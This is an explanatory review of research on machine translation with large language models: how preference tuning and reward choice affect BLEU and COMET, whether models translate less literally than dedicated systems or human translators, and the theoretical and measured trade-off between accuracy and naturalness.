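*A Preference-driven Paradigm for Enhanced Translation with Large Language Models* collected ratings from professional translators. The researchers first trained Vicuna on translations to make VicunaMT. For each of 4,400 source sentences, two translators then rated the reference and four of VicunaMT's translations on a scale from 1 to 6.

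The rating scale explicitly rewarded style. A translation with the full meaning and no grammatical errors got a 5 if it didn't sound like something a native speaker would write, and a 6 if it was what a professional would produce. The training loss also accounted for the gap between two ratings, so a slight preference had less effect than a strong one.

The researchers also trained a second copy of VicunaMT by SFT on the references for the same sentences. The table compares BLEU scores, and its last column shows how much preference learning improved human ratings over the original VicunaMT.

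| Direction | VicunaMT | SFT on references | Preference learning | Human gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 29.26 | 31.12 | 30.63 | +3.7% |
| English to German | 25.70 | 24.72 | 24.63 | +4.4% |
| English to Chinese | 29.98 | 30.07 | 31.52 | +5.6% |
| Chinese to English | 20.61 | 20.38 | 20.44 | +5.7% |

COMET also rose in all four directions. BLEU fell in two of them, but the drop for Chinese to English was only 0.17 points, which is too small to interpret. The drop for English to German was about a point, but BLEU fell just as much for the model trained to imitate the references. The extra training sentences may therefore have caused the drop, whatever the training method.

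The two trained copies make a better comparison because they trained on the same source sentences, though the gaps between them are modest. In English to German, their BLEU scores are nearly equal, but people rated the preference-tuned model 2.5% higher, with a margin of error of 1.7 points. In German to English, the preference-tuned model scored half a BLEU point lower than the SFT model, but people rated it 3.7% higher.

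### A case where BLEU rose as well

In *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*, Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues (2024) tuned a small, dedicated NVIDIA model that translates English into 30 languages. They did this in five rounds. In each round, the latest version of the model generated 65 translations of each of 8,000 sentences. The researchers paired the translation CometKiwi scored highest with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one, which served as the rejected translation, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

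Average BLEU rose from 34.19 to 35.31 on one test set and from 30.31 to 31.21 on another. BLEU rose for every language except Hindi, where it fell by 0.4 points on both sets. COMET-22 and BLEURT rose for all 30 languages.

Professional translators then marked errors in 100 Japanese and 100 Lithuanian sentences, two languages that the tuning had not used. The MQM error score fell from 6.26 to 5.22 in Japanese and from 6.40 to 5.03 in Lithuanian, so the translations did improve.

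BLEU probably rose because this model made so many mistakes before tuning, about one major error per sentence in both languages. Correcting a mistake usually brings a translation closer to the reference, whereas changing an acceptable phrase usually takes it further away. Latvian, for example, respells foreign names, so George Clooney becomes *Džordžs Klūnijs*. The original model did this only occasionally, and the tuned model did it almost every time. If the reference respells the names too, every correction adds matching words.

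A stronger model has fewer such matches to gain, so a change in wording can affect its score more than those gains do. That could help explain why tuning ALMA on its own samples lowered its BLEU score by 0.7 points, even though the setup was similar. It also means a commercial model that already translates accurately can lose more BLEU points from a change of style than a weak one can.

Uhlig and colleagues also tuned a larger English-to-German model whose training data they had. Tuning raised the model's perplexity on that data from 7.2 to 9.4, meaning that it now assigned lower probability to its training translations, while its scores on neural metrics improved. They take this as evidence that typical training translations differ from the ones people prefer. Much of the data comes from the web, where translations may be misaligned, machine-made or full of translationese.

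### Changing the reward

The most direct way to find out how much the reward matters in reinforcement learning is to change it and keep everything else the same. MT-R1-Zero, a 2025 system, combined a lexical reward, BLEU, with a semantic one, CometKiwi. *TAT-R1* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) followed MT-R1-Zero in its choice of Chinese and English training data and compared several rewards on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open general-purpose model. These are the results for English to Chinese.

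| Training | BLEU | CometKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 37.36 | 71.65 | 75.46 |
| SFT on references | 33.42 | 68.58 | 75.19 |
| Reward: COMET-22 | 36.12 | 75.79 | 79.42 |
| Reward: COMET-22 and BLEU | 40.98 | 71.33 | 77.08 |
| Reward: COMET-22 and key words | 39.45 | 75.57 | 78.65 |

Adding BLEU to the reward raised the BLEU score by almost 5 points and eliminated the gain on CometKiwi. Only the reward had changed, so this is strong evidence that it can move a model toward or away from the wording of references. COMET-22 is a reference-based metric, yet rewarding it alone lowered BLEU by more than a point. The pattern was weaker from Chinese to English. The COMET-22 reward left BLEU about the same, and adding BLEU to the reward raised the BLEU score by nearly 3 points and lowered CometKiwi by 1.7.

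The last row shows that this trade-off can be reduced. Li and colleagues used a program to match each noun in the source to its translation in the reference, then rewarded the model for translating it the same way. The model also received smaller rewards for the order of these words and for including them in its reasoning. This recovered more than two thirds of the BLEU difference with almost no loss on CometKiwi. Nouns have fewer valid translations than sentence structures or conjunctions do, so matching the reference on nouns is more likely to reflect accuracy. The paper has no human ratings to confirm that.

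A lower BLEU score after training with a semantic reward can also mean that the model has learned less. In the Tibetan–Chinese experiment from *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored lower on BLEU than the SFT model, and the model judge preferred the SFT translations. The judge favored the reinforcement learning model only for writing Tibetan headlines.

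The semantic reward didn't lower BLEU in that experiment either. The reinforcement-learned model had a BLEU score of 0.40 after SFT on 5,000 sentence pairs, and training with the reward raised it to 0.45. The other model, which had SFT on the full dataset of about 95,000 pairs, also scored higher on similarity of meaning to the reference, 0.83 against 0.72, even though the reward measured this similarity. The simplest explanation is that SFT taught the model more about translating this material, much of which describes images.

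The reward therefore strongly influences style but doesn't determine it alone. In the ALMA experiments where xCOMET-QE picked both translations in every pair, chrF for translation out of English ranged from 46.82 when the pairs excluded GPT-4's translations to 50.67 when they excluded the human references. Predicting how tuning will change a model's wording requires knowing both what the reward favors and which translations it compares.

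Outsiders know neither of these things about commercial models. InstructGPT's raters ranked model outputs, and if today's developers still work that way, the closest parallels are the two experiments that tuned a model on its own samples. BLEU fell by less than a point in one and rose by about a point in the other. If a commercial model scores 10 points lower than a rival, something more is needed to explain the gap. For example, its raters could have rewarded something other than good translation, or the models could have differed before preference tuning began.

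## Whether language models translate less literally

A large score gap between a commercial model and a rival could also come from freer translation that has little to do with preference tuning. People often say that language models translate more freely than dedicated translation systems, which learn mainly from pairs of texts and their translations. The evidence looks contradictory at first, partly because studies measure literalness differently and use different points of comparison.

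### How to measure literalness

*Do GPTs Produce Less Literal Translations?* (Raunak, Menezes and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "He survived by the skin of his teeth." A dedicated translation system translated it into French as *Il a survécu par la peau de ses dents*, which copies the idiom word for word and sounds odd. GPT-3 wrote *Il a survécu de justesse* ("He narrowly survived").

One way to measure the difference is to have a program align each source word with the word that translates it, then count the source words left unaligned. In the literal version, "skin" aligns with *peau* and "teeth" with *dents*. In GPT-3's version, "skin" is unaligned. A freer translation usually leaves more source words unaligned, but so does one that drops a clause. The count is therefore informative only when the translations are about equally good.

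Word order is another clue to how literal a translation is. If you draw a line from each source word to its translation, the lines cross more often when the translation rearranges the sentence. For the headline "Time is running out for Iran nuclear deal, Germany says", Microsoft Translator kept "Germany says" at the end of the German sentence. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 moved it to the front, so the lines for those two words cross all the others. Counting crossings works poorly for languages whose grammar requires a different word order from the source. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026) tested the count on idioms with one literal and one idiomatic translation. The count correctly distinguished the two in 76% of cases in Spanish but only 20% in Japanese.

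Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds the translation when it can't see the source:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

Here $w_1,\dots,w_N$ are the tokens of the translation. A perplexity of 28 means that predicting the next token is, on average, as hard for the model as choosing among 28 equally likely ones. *Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a German phrase that one model translated as "gain more quality of life", which had a perplexity of 620.5. "Improve the quality of life" scored 27.6. But perplexity measures predictability, so rare names raise it, and a fluent mistranslation can have a low score.

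Researchers also look at how much different systems' translations overlap, assuming that literal translations will resemble each other. Low overlap can also come from mistakes or unusual wording.

These measures don't use a reference translation, and a freer translation isn't always further from the reference. Suppose the human reference were *Il s'en est sorti de justesse* ("He narrowly got out of it"). Counting the full stop as a word, four of the six words in GPT-3's version match that reference, compared with three of the ten in the literal version. Free wording lowers BLEU only if the reference is more literal or is free in a different way.

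### GPT models and dedicated systems in 2023

Raunak and colleagues compared text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, two models from the GPT-3 family, with Microsoft Translator and with Facebook's winning system from WMT 2021. The systems received similar quality scores from a reference-free metric, but the GPT models consistently left more source words unaligned. The GPT models also followed the source's word order less closely when translating out of English, while the word-order results for translation into English were mixed.

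The researchers then asked annotators to pick the more literal translation in 100 pairs for each of six language directions. The remaining pairs were mostly ties.

| Direction | Microsoft Translator more literal | text-davinci-003 more literal |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 52 | 32 |
| English to Chinese | 42 | 32 |
| English to Russian | 41 | 37 |
| German to English | 48 | 26 |
| Chinese to English | 42 | 38 |
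| Russian to English | 52 | 28 |

Annotators more often chose Microsoft Translator's output as more literal in every direction, though in two of them the difference was only four sentences. The paper limits its main conclusion to translation out of English, because the automatic measures were clearest there. But the average difference in the annotators' choices was larger for translation into English (about 17 sentences) than out of it (about 11).

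Idioms had the largest effect. On 5,712 English sentences containing idioms, text-davinci-002 left 18.1% of source words unaligned, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft Translator and 14.5% for Facebook's system. It also scored slightly higher on quality than either system. In a second test, the researchers had text-davinci-002 write sentences around an idiom, a name or a descriptive phrase, then compared its German translations with Microsoft's. It left more words unaligned for all three kinds, but its quality score was higher only for idioms. Some of its less literal translation was therefore the correct way to translate an idiom. The model may have had an advantage in the second test because it wrote the sentences.

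These models are now several generations old. *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation* tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Google's translation service on four language pairs and found that sentences with verbal idioms were still harder than others for all three. The average extra difficulty was similar, at 0.10 for GPT-4.1, 0.11 for GPT-5.1 and 0.13 for Google on the paper's scale. GPT models may therefore no longer have much special advantage with idioms.

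Raunak and colleagues suggest two possible causes for the difference they found. Dedicated systems learn from parallel text, which contains translationese and even the output of older translation systems. GPT models learned to translate mostly from ordinary text, without explicit training on parallel text. Neither cause involves preference tuning, so if this explanation is right, an untuned language model might also translate more freely than a dedicated system.

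### GPT-4 and human translators

Other researchers have found that language models translate too literally. Li and colleagues asked three professional translators to mark unnatural, overly literal passages in translations of whole documents, from English into Chinese and from German into English. In more than 40% of GPT-4's translations, the marks covered more than a fifth of the text, the researchers' threshold for substantial translationese.

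GPT-4 didn't produce the most natural translations either. In English-to-Chinese translation, the figure was 36% for ALMA-13B-R, the version of ALMA tuned with CPO, and 76% for Mistral 7B, a small general-purpose model. Asking for a natural style in the prompt didn't reliably help, and in one comparison GPT-4's figure rose from 50% to 53%. Having GPT-4 polish its own translation cut its figure from 43% to 25%, so it can evidently write more naturally than it does when simply asked to translate.

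The researchers suspected that supervised fine-tuning was the cause. In a sample of ALMA's training data, 40.4% of the English–Chinese examples and 34.2% of the German–English ones had substantial translationese. They then trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on different translations of the same roughly 30,000 source sentences, and had the professionals rank the copies' output for naturalness, with lower ranks being better.

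| Translations used for training | English to Chinese | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| Human references | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4's direct translations | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Human references polished by GPT-4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

This is good evidence that fine-tuning data affects how literally a model translates, and it agrees with the Norwegian experiment by Samuel and colleagues, in which training on translated text made a model less fluent. It is weaker evidence about what causes GPT-4's translationese, because OpenAI hasn't published the model's training data. The researchers also left the effect of reinforcement learning for future work.

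In the second row, the copy trained on GPT-4's direct translations was only slightly more natural than the one trained on human references, which came mostly from WMT. GPT-4's default translations may therefore be about as literal as the human ones. If so, greater naturalness wouldn't explain a low score against those references.

*Benchmarking GPT-4 against Human Translators* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with junior, mid-level and senior professionals hired for the study, who were not allowed to use machine translation. Expert annotators marked errors without knowing who had produced each translation. GPT-4's error score for fluency was 12.95, close to the junior translators' 12.74 but more than twice the senior translators' 5.93. Seamless, a dedicated translation system from Meta, scored 17.37.

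The annotators used the category "unnatural flow" for translations that were too literal or sounded wrong. GPT-4 translated an English user's complaint, "It's just a white screen", literally into Chinese, while a human translator wrote that the page was blank. A benefit of GPT-4's literalness was that it almost never invented anything, whereas one human translator mistranslated a description of an athlete "entering his 2nd year" as saying that he was two years old.

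Much of the disagreement comes from what the models were compared with. Raunak and colleagues compared GPT models with dedicated systems, while the two later studies judged GPT-4 by the standards of professional translators. A model can translate less literally than Microsoft Translator and still be too literal for a native speaker. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) cites research that found language models produced more varied text than dedicated systems, but text that was still clearly distinguishable from human writing.

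Language models don't always do better than dedicated translation systems. Yan and colleagues found similar levels of unnatural flow in GPT-4 and Seamless, a dedicated system, although GPT-4 made fewer fluency errors overall.

### Newer models on the same scale

Marmonier and colleagues compared how literally people, dedicated translation systems and newer language models translate. They used 960 English passages with professional translations into 54 languages and regional varieties, and combined six measures into an index from 0 to 1, where higher means more literal. The index leaves out word-order crossings, which had been the least reliable measure. To avoid mistaking errors for free translation, they kept only translations with a MetricX error of 5 or less. The error column below covers all the translations, including those they later removed.

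| Translator | Literalness index | MetricX error |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.5819 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.5939 | 3.3 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.6029 | 10.5 |
| OLMo 3 32B, before reinforcement learning | 0.6098 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.6107 | 6.3 |
| NLLB 3.3B (dedicated system) | 0.6145 | 6.9 |
| NLLB 3.3B, choosing words by random sampling | 0.5825 | 13.3 |

On literalness, Gemma 4 is almost two thirds of the way from NLLB to the human translators, while Qwen3 is only about an eighth of the way. The claim that language models translate less literally is therefore true of some current models but hardly true of others.

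The last row shows that an inaccurate translation can look like a free one on the index. Random sampling made NLLB score about as free as a human translator while nearly doubling its error score. This can happen because the index relies most on how similar the source and the translation are in meaning, as measured by a neural network. The quality filter should remove the worst cases, but it compares translations with a human reference, so it may also remove good translations with unusual wording.

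The two versions of OLMo come closest to a before-and-after test of later training. The final model is slightly less literal, by about a fifth of the gap between NLLB and the human translators. In French the difference almost disappears (0.6449 against 0.6472). The final model also made slightly more errors, and fewer than a third of either version's translations passed the filter. The comparison is therefore very weak evidence that later training makes translations freer.

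If human translators are the freest, the references for these texts were generally less literal than the models' translations, so a model would more often lose points for being too literal. The usual explanation for a low score is the opposite, that a natural translation loses points against a literal reference. Other test sets may be different, because many references contain translationese. References made by correcting machine output are likely to be even more literal. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that such text still shows translationese after a person has edited it.

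Models can also end up translating more freely than people. When Marmonier and colleagues asked the models to improve their own translations up to five times, without mentioning literalness, the translations generally became less literal. Gemma 4 31B ended at 0.5254, well below the human figure. Its MetricX error rose from 3.5 for the first version to 4.1 for the fifth. The increase could reflect a real loss of quality or a penalty for moving away from the reference. It could also reflect which passages the model chose to revise that many times, since it usually stopped after about three versions.

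### Reasoning models and subtitles

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they might translate more freely. *From Utterance to Vividity* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on subtitles by asking several models for "expressive and vivid" translations of 2,000 lines in each direction, then calculating BLEU between every pair of translations. These are the English-to-Chinese scores for two chat models and two reasoning models, first against another chat model, Qwen-Max, and then against the human subtitles.

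| Compared with | GPT-4o (chat) | Claude Opus 4.1 (chat) | GPT-5 (reasoning) | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | 49.3 | 57.5 | 38.4 | 38.3 |
| Human subtitles | 27.1 | 28.9 | 23.0 | 24.5 |

The chat models' translations resemble each other more than the reasoning models' do, and the human subtitles overlap least with the other translations. Cui and colleagues conclude that chat models translate literally, while reasoning models and people translate more freely.

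But the reasoning models are also further from the human subtitles than the chat models are, so if they translate more freely, they do it differently from the human subtitlers. With the human subtitles as the reference, GPT-5 would score 4 to 6 BLEU points below the chat models, even if its lines were just as good. This is the clearest case here of how free wording could lower a commercial model's score.

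The prompt asked for vivid wording, so the result may not apply to ordinary translation requests. The models also come from different companies and differ in much more than reasoning. Marmonier and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by turning reasoning on and off in the same models, with a neutral prompt. Reasoning made no significant difference to literalness for Gemma 4 31B or Qwen3. Only a smaller Gemma model translated somewhat more freely with reasoning on.

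Subtitles are also an unusually free kind of translation. Cui and colleagues had GPT-4o translate existing German translations back into English, then compared the results with the English originals. A literal translation should produce a closer match than a free one. BLEU was 15.0 for subtitles, 17.2 for books and 25.0 for news. The pattern isn't perfect, as one collection of legislation scored only 19.9, below the Bible at 22.6. Still, a model that translates everything literally would probably lose more points on subtitles than on news.

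### When BLEU collapses and COMET doesn't

*Evaluating o1-Like LLMs* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a much bigger gap between metrics. QwQ, an open reasoning model from the makers of Qwen, lost far more on BLEU than on COMET-22.

| Model | German to English: BLEU | COMET-22 | English to Chinese: BLEU | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 43.73 | 87.03 | 41.99 | 86.00 |
| OpenAI o1 (reasoning) | 43.55 | 87.54 | 43.93 | 88.51 |
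| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 40.91 | 84.77 | 41.23 | 87.44 |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 13.09 | 83.07 | 39.63 | 80.37 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that reasoning leads to more varied wording, which BLEU penalizes but COMET doesn't. o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are evidence against this, because they also reason but score about as well as ChatGPT on both metrics. The suggestion also doesn't explain why QwQ's BLEU score hardly fell in Chinese, where its COMET-22 score fell further.

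Extra text better explains much of the drop. The researchers found that QwQ often rambled or explained the source instead of translating it. Their prompt may have encouraged this, because it gave the source text first and then asked for a translation of "the following" sentences. When given a short Chinese phrase about selling spare exercise books, QwQ treated the sentences as missing, made up several, and translated those.

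A few such answers could produce QwQ's German-to-English scores. Suppose a model translates as well as ChatGPT, but one in ten of its answers is 600 words long instead of 25. Its total output would be about 3.3 times as long as it should be. If none of the extra text matched the references, BLEU would fall from 43.73 to about 13, QwQ's score. COMET-22 would fall much less because it averages segment scores. This scenario is plausible because the researchers found that reasoning models failed to follow instructions in roughly 3% to 10% of cases on another test.

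On one Chinese-to-English test, QwQ scored 1.89 on BLEU, while most of the better models scored 24 to 31. Style alone is very unlikely to explain a score that low, since the best German systems still scored 13 to 15 against Freitag and colleagues' heavily paraphrased references. Anyone with QwQ's outputs could settle the question by extracting the translations and rescoring them.

### Translations that flatten the tone

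Free wording can make a translation sound natural, but it can also change the tone of the original. Havaldar and colleagues trained a separate model for each language on native speakers' ratings to score politeness, intimacy or formality from 0 to 1. They then checked how well the score of each source text predicted the score of its translation.

Translations tended toward neutral politeness, and very rude and very polite messages mostly disappeared. Politeness scores for text by native speakers had a standard deviation of 0.23 in Spanish and 0.20 in both Japanese and Chinese. For GPT-4's translations into those languages, the figures were 0.14, 0.10 and 0.10.

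Some of this may come from the measurement. The scoring models were typically off by about 0.16 on politeness, which is large compared with these spreads, and the native texts weren't translations of the same messages. But changing the prompt did bring the translations closer to the source. With a plain prompt, the correlation between the source's politeness and the politeness of GPT-4's translation averaged 0.53. It rose to 0.60 when the prompt asked GPT-4 to preserve the style, and to 0.70 when the prompt included suitable examples by native speakers. Bilingual annotators preferred the translations made with examples to those made with only the instruction 61% of the time.

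The study doesn't show whether preference tuning makes the problem worse. Google Translate preserved style best of all the systems tested, but its average correlation was only 0.58. The smaller dedicated system NLLB did much worse.

Scores from CometKiwi and GEMBA, a model judge that works without a reference, had little or no positive relationship with how well a translation preserved style, and for some systems the relationship was negative. Comparing a translation with a reference that keeps the source's tone might reveal a loss of style. A translation that has lost that tone should score lower, however natural it sounds.

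## Whether more natural wording costs accuracy

A translation that turns an angry complaint into a mild one may read well, but it loses part of the meaning. If natural wording usually reduces accuracy in this way, a commercial model's style would be a reason to expect less accurate translations, and its lower score might be partly deserved. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* argues mathematically that the best possible systems can't avoid a trade-off between accuracy and naturalness. What this implies for real translations depends on how the paper defines the two terms.

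### The definitions

In the paper, a measure of accuracy is any metric that compares a translation with a reference, the source or both, and gives a perfect match the best score. This includes COMET and CometKiwi, but also BLEU and chrF. The "accuracy" in the theorem can therefore be just closeness to the reference, so "metric score" is a safer name.

Naturalness is a property of a system's output as a whole. A system that translates into German is perfectly natural if no reader can tell a large collection of its translations from a collection of texts first written in German. By this definition, a system that ignores the source and prints random German passages is perfectly natural, though it is useless for translation.

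The paper also assumes that the standard for natural German doesn't depend on the source language. Otherwise the same German sentence could count as natural when translated from English and unnatural when translated from Japanese.

### The theorem

The main formula gives the highest metric score that any system can reach while being at least as natural as some level $N$:

$$A(N)=\max_{Q}\,\{-\Delta(Q)\}\quad\text{subject to}\quad -D(Q_y,R_y)\ge N$$

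$Q$ is a translation system, and $\Delta(Q)$ is its average error on the chosen metric. $Q_y$ is the distribution of the system's output, and $R_y$ is the distribution of text originally written in the target language. $D$ measures how different the two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. Plotting $A(N)$ for every $N$ gives a curve called the frontier, which no system can cross.

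The paper proves that this curve never rises as $N$ increases, because a stricter demand for naturalness leaves fewer systems to choose from. It also proves that the curve is concave if $D$ is convex, as many common distance measures are. The proof takes the best systems at two levels of naturalness and picks one of them at random for each text. The mixture's metric score is the average of the two, and its naturalness is at least the average, so the curve never falls below the straight line between them. The metric score lost for each extra unit of naturalness therefore grows as a system approaches perfect naturalness.

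Both results are consistent with a completely flat curve, so they don't prove that more natural wording reduces accuracy. A separate argument supports that claim. The system with the best possible metric score produces a particular mix of texts, which would match native writing exactly only by a remarkable coincidence. The researchers conclude that there is almost always a trade-off, but the theorem doesn't give its size. They expect it to be mild between Spanish and Catalan and larger between German and Japanese.

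Their example is the German sentence *Meine Lehrerin ist nett*. The translation "My teacher is nice" is natural but omits that the teacher is a woman. "My female teacher is nice" includes this but sounds odd.

The metric score can also fall without any loss of meaning. Suppose translators and native writers both word a phrase one way 70% of the time and another, equally accurate way 30% of the time, and the metric measures how often a system's wording matches the reference. A system that always uses the common wording scores 70%. A system that varies its wording as native writers do scores $0.7^2+0.3^2=58\%$. The second system scores lower even though its translations are equally accurate and, by the paper's definition, more natural.

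### Why chasing a metric first helps naturalness and then hurts it

A weak system makes mistakes, such as garbled clauses and untranslated words, that make its translations both less accurate and less natural. Training it to score higher on a reference-based metric removes many of these mistakes, so the output also becomes more natural. Once few mistakes are left, the system can raise its score mostly by giving up some naturalness. For example, it might follow the source more closely than a native writer would. The paper uses this to explain why systems that overfit to a metric can start to sound worse.

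As fluency improves, scores on some metrics seem to stop rising sooner than on others. When the researchers plotted scores against human fluency ratings, scores on neural metrics kept rising up to higher fluency ratings than scores on older metrics did. This fits Freitag and colleagues' post-editing result, in which BLEU fell as the German became more natural.

Near the frontier, a single number also can't rank systems on both qualities. In this invented example, lower is better:

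| | Accuracy errors | Fluency errors | Sum | Sum with accuracy counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| System B | 1.4 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

B scores higher on the plain sum, but A scores higher if accuracy counts double. Any single score has a weighting like this built in, and in a neural metric nobody can read that weighting directly.

### The test on WMT24 systems

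The researchers tested the theory on translations from WMT's 2024 competition. To approximate the frontier for English to German, they used Gemini 1.5 Flash to generate 1,024 translations of each sentence. They then selected the candidate with the best weighted sum of metric score (chrF or COMET) and naturalness, repeating this with many different weights. They measured naturalness by how predictable the text was to Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, compared with 20,000 entries from German news.

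The resulting curve fell and was concave, as the theorem predicts. This is weak confirmation, because picking candidates by a weighted sum produces a curve of that shape from almost any set. The curve is also too optimistic, because the program could choose the best candidate for each sentence after seeing the candidates' scores.

The plots included a second human translation and systems such as Claude 3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, online translation services, and Unbabel's purpose-built translation model, Tower 70B. All the systems fell below the curve, and those that human raters had ranked highest came closest to it. News is a questionable standard here, because the test set also contained social media posts, and natural posts may be less predictable than natural news.

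The more informative plots used human MQM ratings for three language directions and counted accuracy and fluency errors separately. Weaker systems with better accuracy also tended to have better fluency, but among the strongest systems better accuracy went with worse fluency, most clearly for English to German and Japanese to Chinese. Unbabel's system, which the paper describes as clearly optimized for COMET, led on the automatic metrics. Its accuracy was strong but its fluency was weaker, and human raters preferred other systems.

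The system that best fits the theory is a dedicated one that lost naturalness. The paper doesn't draw a general contrast between commercial chat models and dedicated systems. No frontier could be calculated for the human ratings, so we don't know how much the best systems could have improved on both accuracy and naturalness.

The reversal may also come from looking only at the top systems. A system with many accuracy errors can be among the best overall only if it has few fluency errors, so accuracy and fluency can be negatively related within this group even if they are otherwise unrelated. Another possible reason is that Briakou and colleagues found refusals and notes in these same outputs. Annotators mostly marked them with labels that the paper counts as accuracy errors, so some of the commercial models' apparent inaccuracy may have nothing to do with wording.

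### Improving on both at once

A system below the accuracy-naturalness frontier can become more natural without losing accuracy. *Multi-perspective Alignment for Increasing Naturalness in Neural Machine Translation* (2025) describes an English-to-Dutch literary translation system trained with rewards for both naturalness and preserving content. The best model's translations had a richer vocabulary and read more like human writing, with no loss of accuracy. Preference tuning could do the same for a commercial model if the raters rewarded both naturalness and accuracy.

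The theorem also doesn't show whether a particular free translation is inaccurate. It doesn't define how natural a single sentence is, and the paper notes that many translations are both fluent and perfectly accurate. Someone has to compare a free translation with the source to find out whether it has lost something.

### Simpson's paradox

People who rate translations often find that accuracy and fluency go together. Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, show that the two can still trade off among translations of the same sentence. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds across a whole dataset reverses within its groups.

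Suppose three systems translate an easy sentence and a hard one, and raters score each translation out of 25. The numbers are invented.

| System | Easy: accuracy | Easy: fluency | Hard: accuracy | Hard: fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 25 | 23 | 15 | 13 |
| Middle | 24 | 24 | 14 | 14 |
| Free | 23 | 25 | 13 | 15 |

Within each sentence, accuracy falls by one point for every point that fluency rises, so the correlation is −1. Across all six translations, the correlation is +0.95, because the easy sentence scores high on both measures and the hard one scores low on both. This difference in difficulty hides the trade-off, but the systems' averages still show it. The literal system averages 20 for accuracy and 18 for fluency, and the free system averages 18 for accuracy and 20 for fluency. So a strong positive correlation across a test set is not evidence that the more fluent of two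 systems is also the more accurate.

Lim and colleagues looked for this pattern in WMT translations of 11,219 source segments, mostly single sentences, with about ten different translations of each. They scored accuracy and fluency by subtracting points from 25 for each error annotators had marked, typically 5 for a major error and 1 for a minor one. The two scores had a correlation of +0.39 across the whole collection, but a negative correlation within most individual segments. In a second collection, of translations into Russian by trainee translators, most segments again showed a trade-off, but the overall correlation was close to zero (−0.09).

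One of the WMT sentences was "I issued you a refund of the book." These are three of its eight German translations:

| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| *Ich gab Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches.* | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| *Ich habe Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches ausgestellt.* | 24.3 | 24.7 |
| *Ich stellte Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches aus.* | 25.0 | 23.0 |

The first uses "gave", which is less exact than "issued". The last uses the exact verb, but in a past tense mostly reserved for formal writing in German. Over all eight translations, the correlation is about −0.76, but the accuracy scores differ by only 2 points. That is the penalty for two minor errors, which are much less serious than a dropped clause.

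Many translations showed no trade-off between accuracy and fluency. In the WMT data, 58.4% of translations had a perfect accuracy score and 55.6% had a perfect fluency score, so at least 14% had both.

Lim and colleagues also offer an explanation based on probability. If $x$ is the source and $y$ is a translation, then

$$p(y\mid x)\propto p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$$

The first factor on the right is high when the source would be easy to recover from the translation, which is a rough measure of accuracy. The second is high when the translation is ordinary text in the target language. Good translations of the same source have a similar, high $p(y\mid x)$. If the product is roughly constant among them, one factor has to fall when the other rises.

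With these probabilities estimated by NLLB, a dedicated translation model, most segments showed a trade-off. But the strength of a segment's trade-off by this measure had almost no correlation (0.02) with its strength in the human ratings. The formula may explain why trade-offs are common, but it doesn't help predict which segments people will see them in.

### How often the more fluent system is less accurate

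In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of translation systems using human MQM ratings from five WMT test sets from 2023 and 2024. In 330 of 463 pairs (71%), one system was better on both accuracy and fluency. In the other 29%, one system was more accurate and the other more fluent.

The researchers also report how often each metric gave the higher score to the system that was both more accurate and more fluent, and which system it scored higher when one was more accurate and the other more fluent. We can use those percentages to work out what it meant when the more fluent system in a pair scored lower.

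| | More fluent system was also more accurate | More fluent system was less accurate |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 330 (71%) | 133 (29%) |
| More fluent system had lower BLEU | 84 (47%) | 93 (53%) |
| More fluent system had lower COMET-22 | 32 (27%) | 88 (73%) |

When the more fluent of two systems had the lower BLEU score, it was about equally likely to be more or less accurate than the other. BLEU alone therefore can't show whether a fluent commercial model has lost accuracy. A lower COMET-22 score was stronger evidence of lower accuracy, because the more fluent system was then less accurate in almost three quarters of pairs.

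These proportions are only a rough guide for any particular model. The pairs overlap, include very small differences, and cover all the rated systems, not just chat models and their rivals. Results also varied between test sets. When one system was better on both qualities, BLEU scored it higher in 88% of pairs for English to German in 2023, but in only 53% for English to Spanish in 2024.

When accuracy and fluency disagreed, the overall MQM score agreed with accuracy 86% of the time on average. Shayegh and colleagues attribute this partly to the choice of systems, which differed more in accuracy than in fluency. Fluency would have more influence on the ranking if the tested systems were all about equally accurate.

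Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, turned this balance into a setting that researchers can adjust by giving some systems more weight than others:

$$\beta=\frac{\text{variance of accuracy scores}}{\text{variance of accuracy scores}+\text{variance of fluency scores}}$$

Changing $\beta$ changed which versions of MetricX and XCOMET agreed best with the human ratings on the 2023 Chinese-to-English data, but the order stayed mostly the same on the 2024 English-to-German data. So a metric's measured agreement with human ratings can depend on whether the systems in the test differed mainly in accuracy or in fluency.

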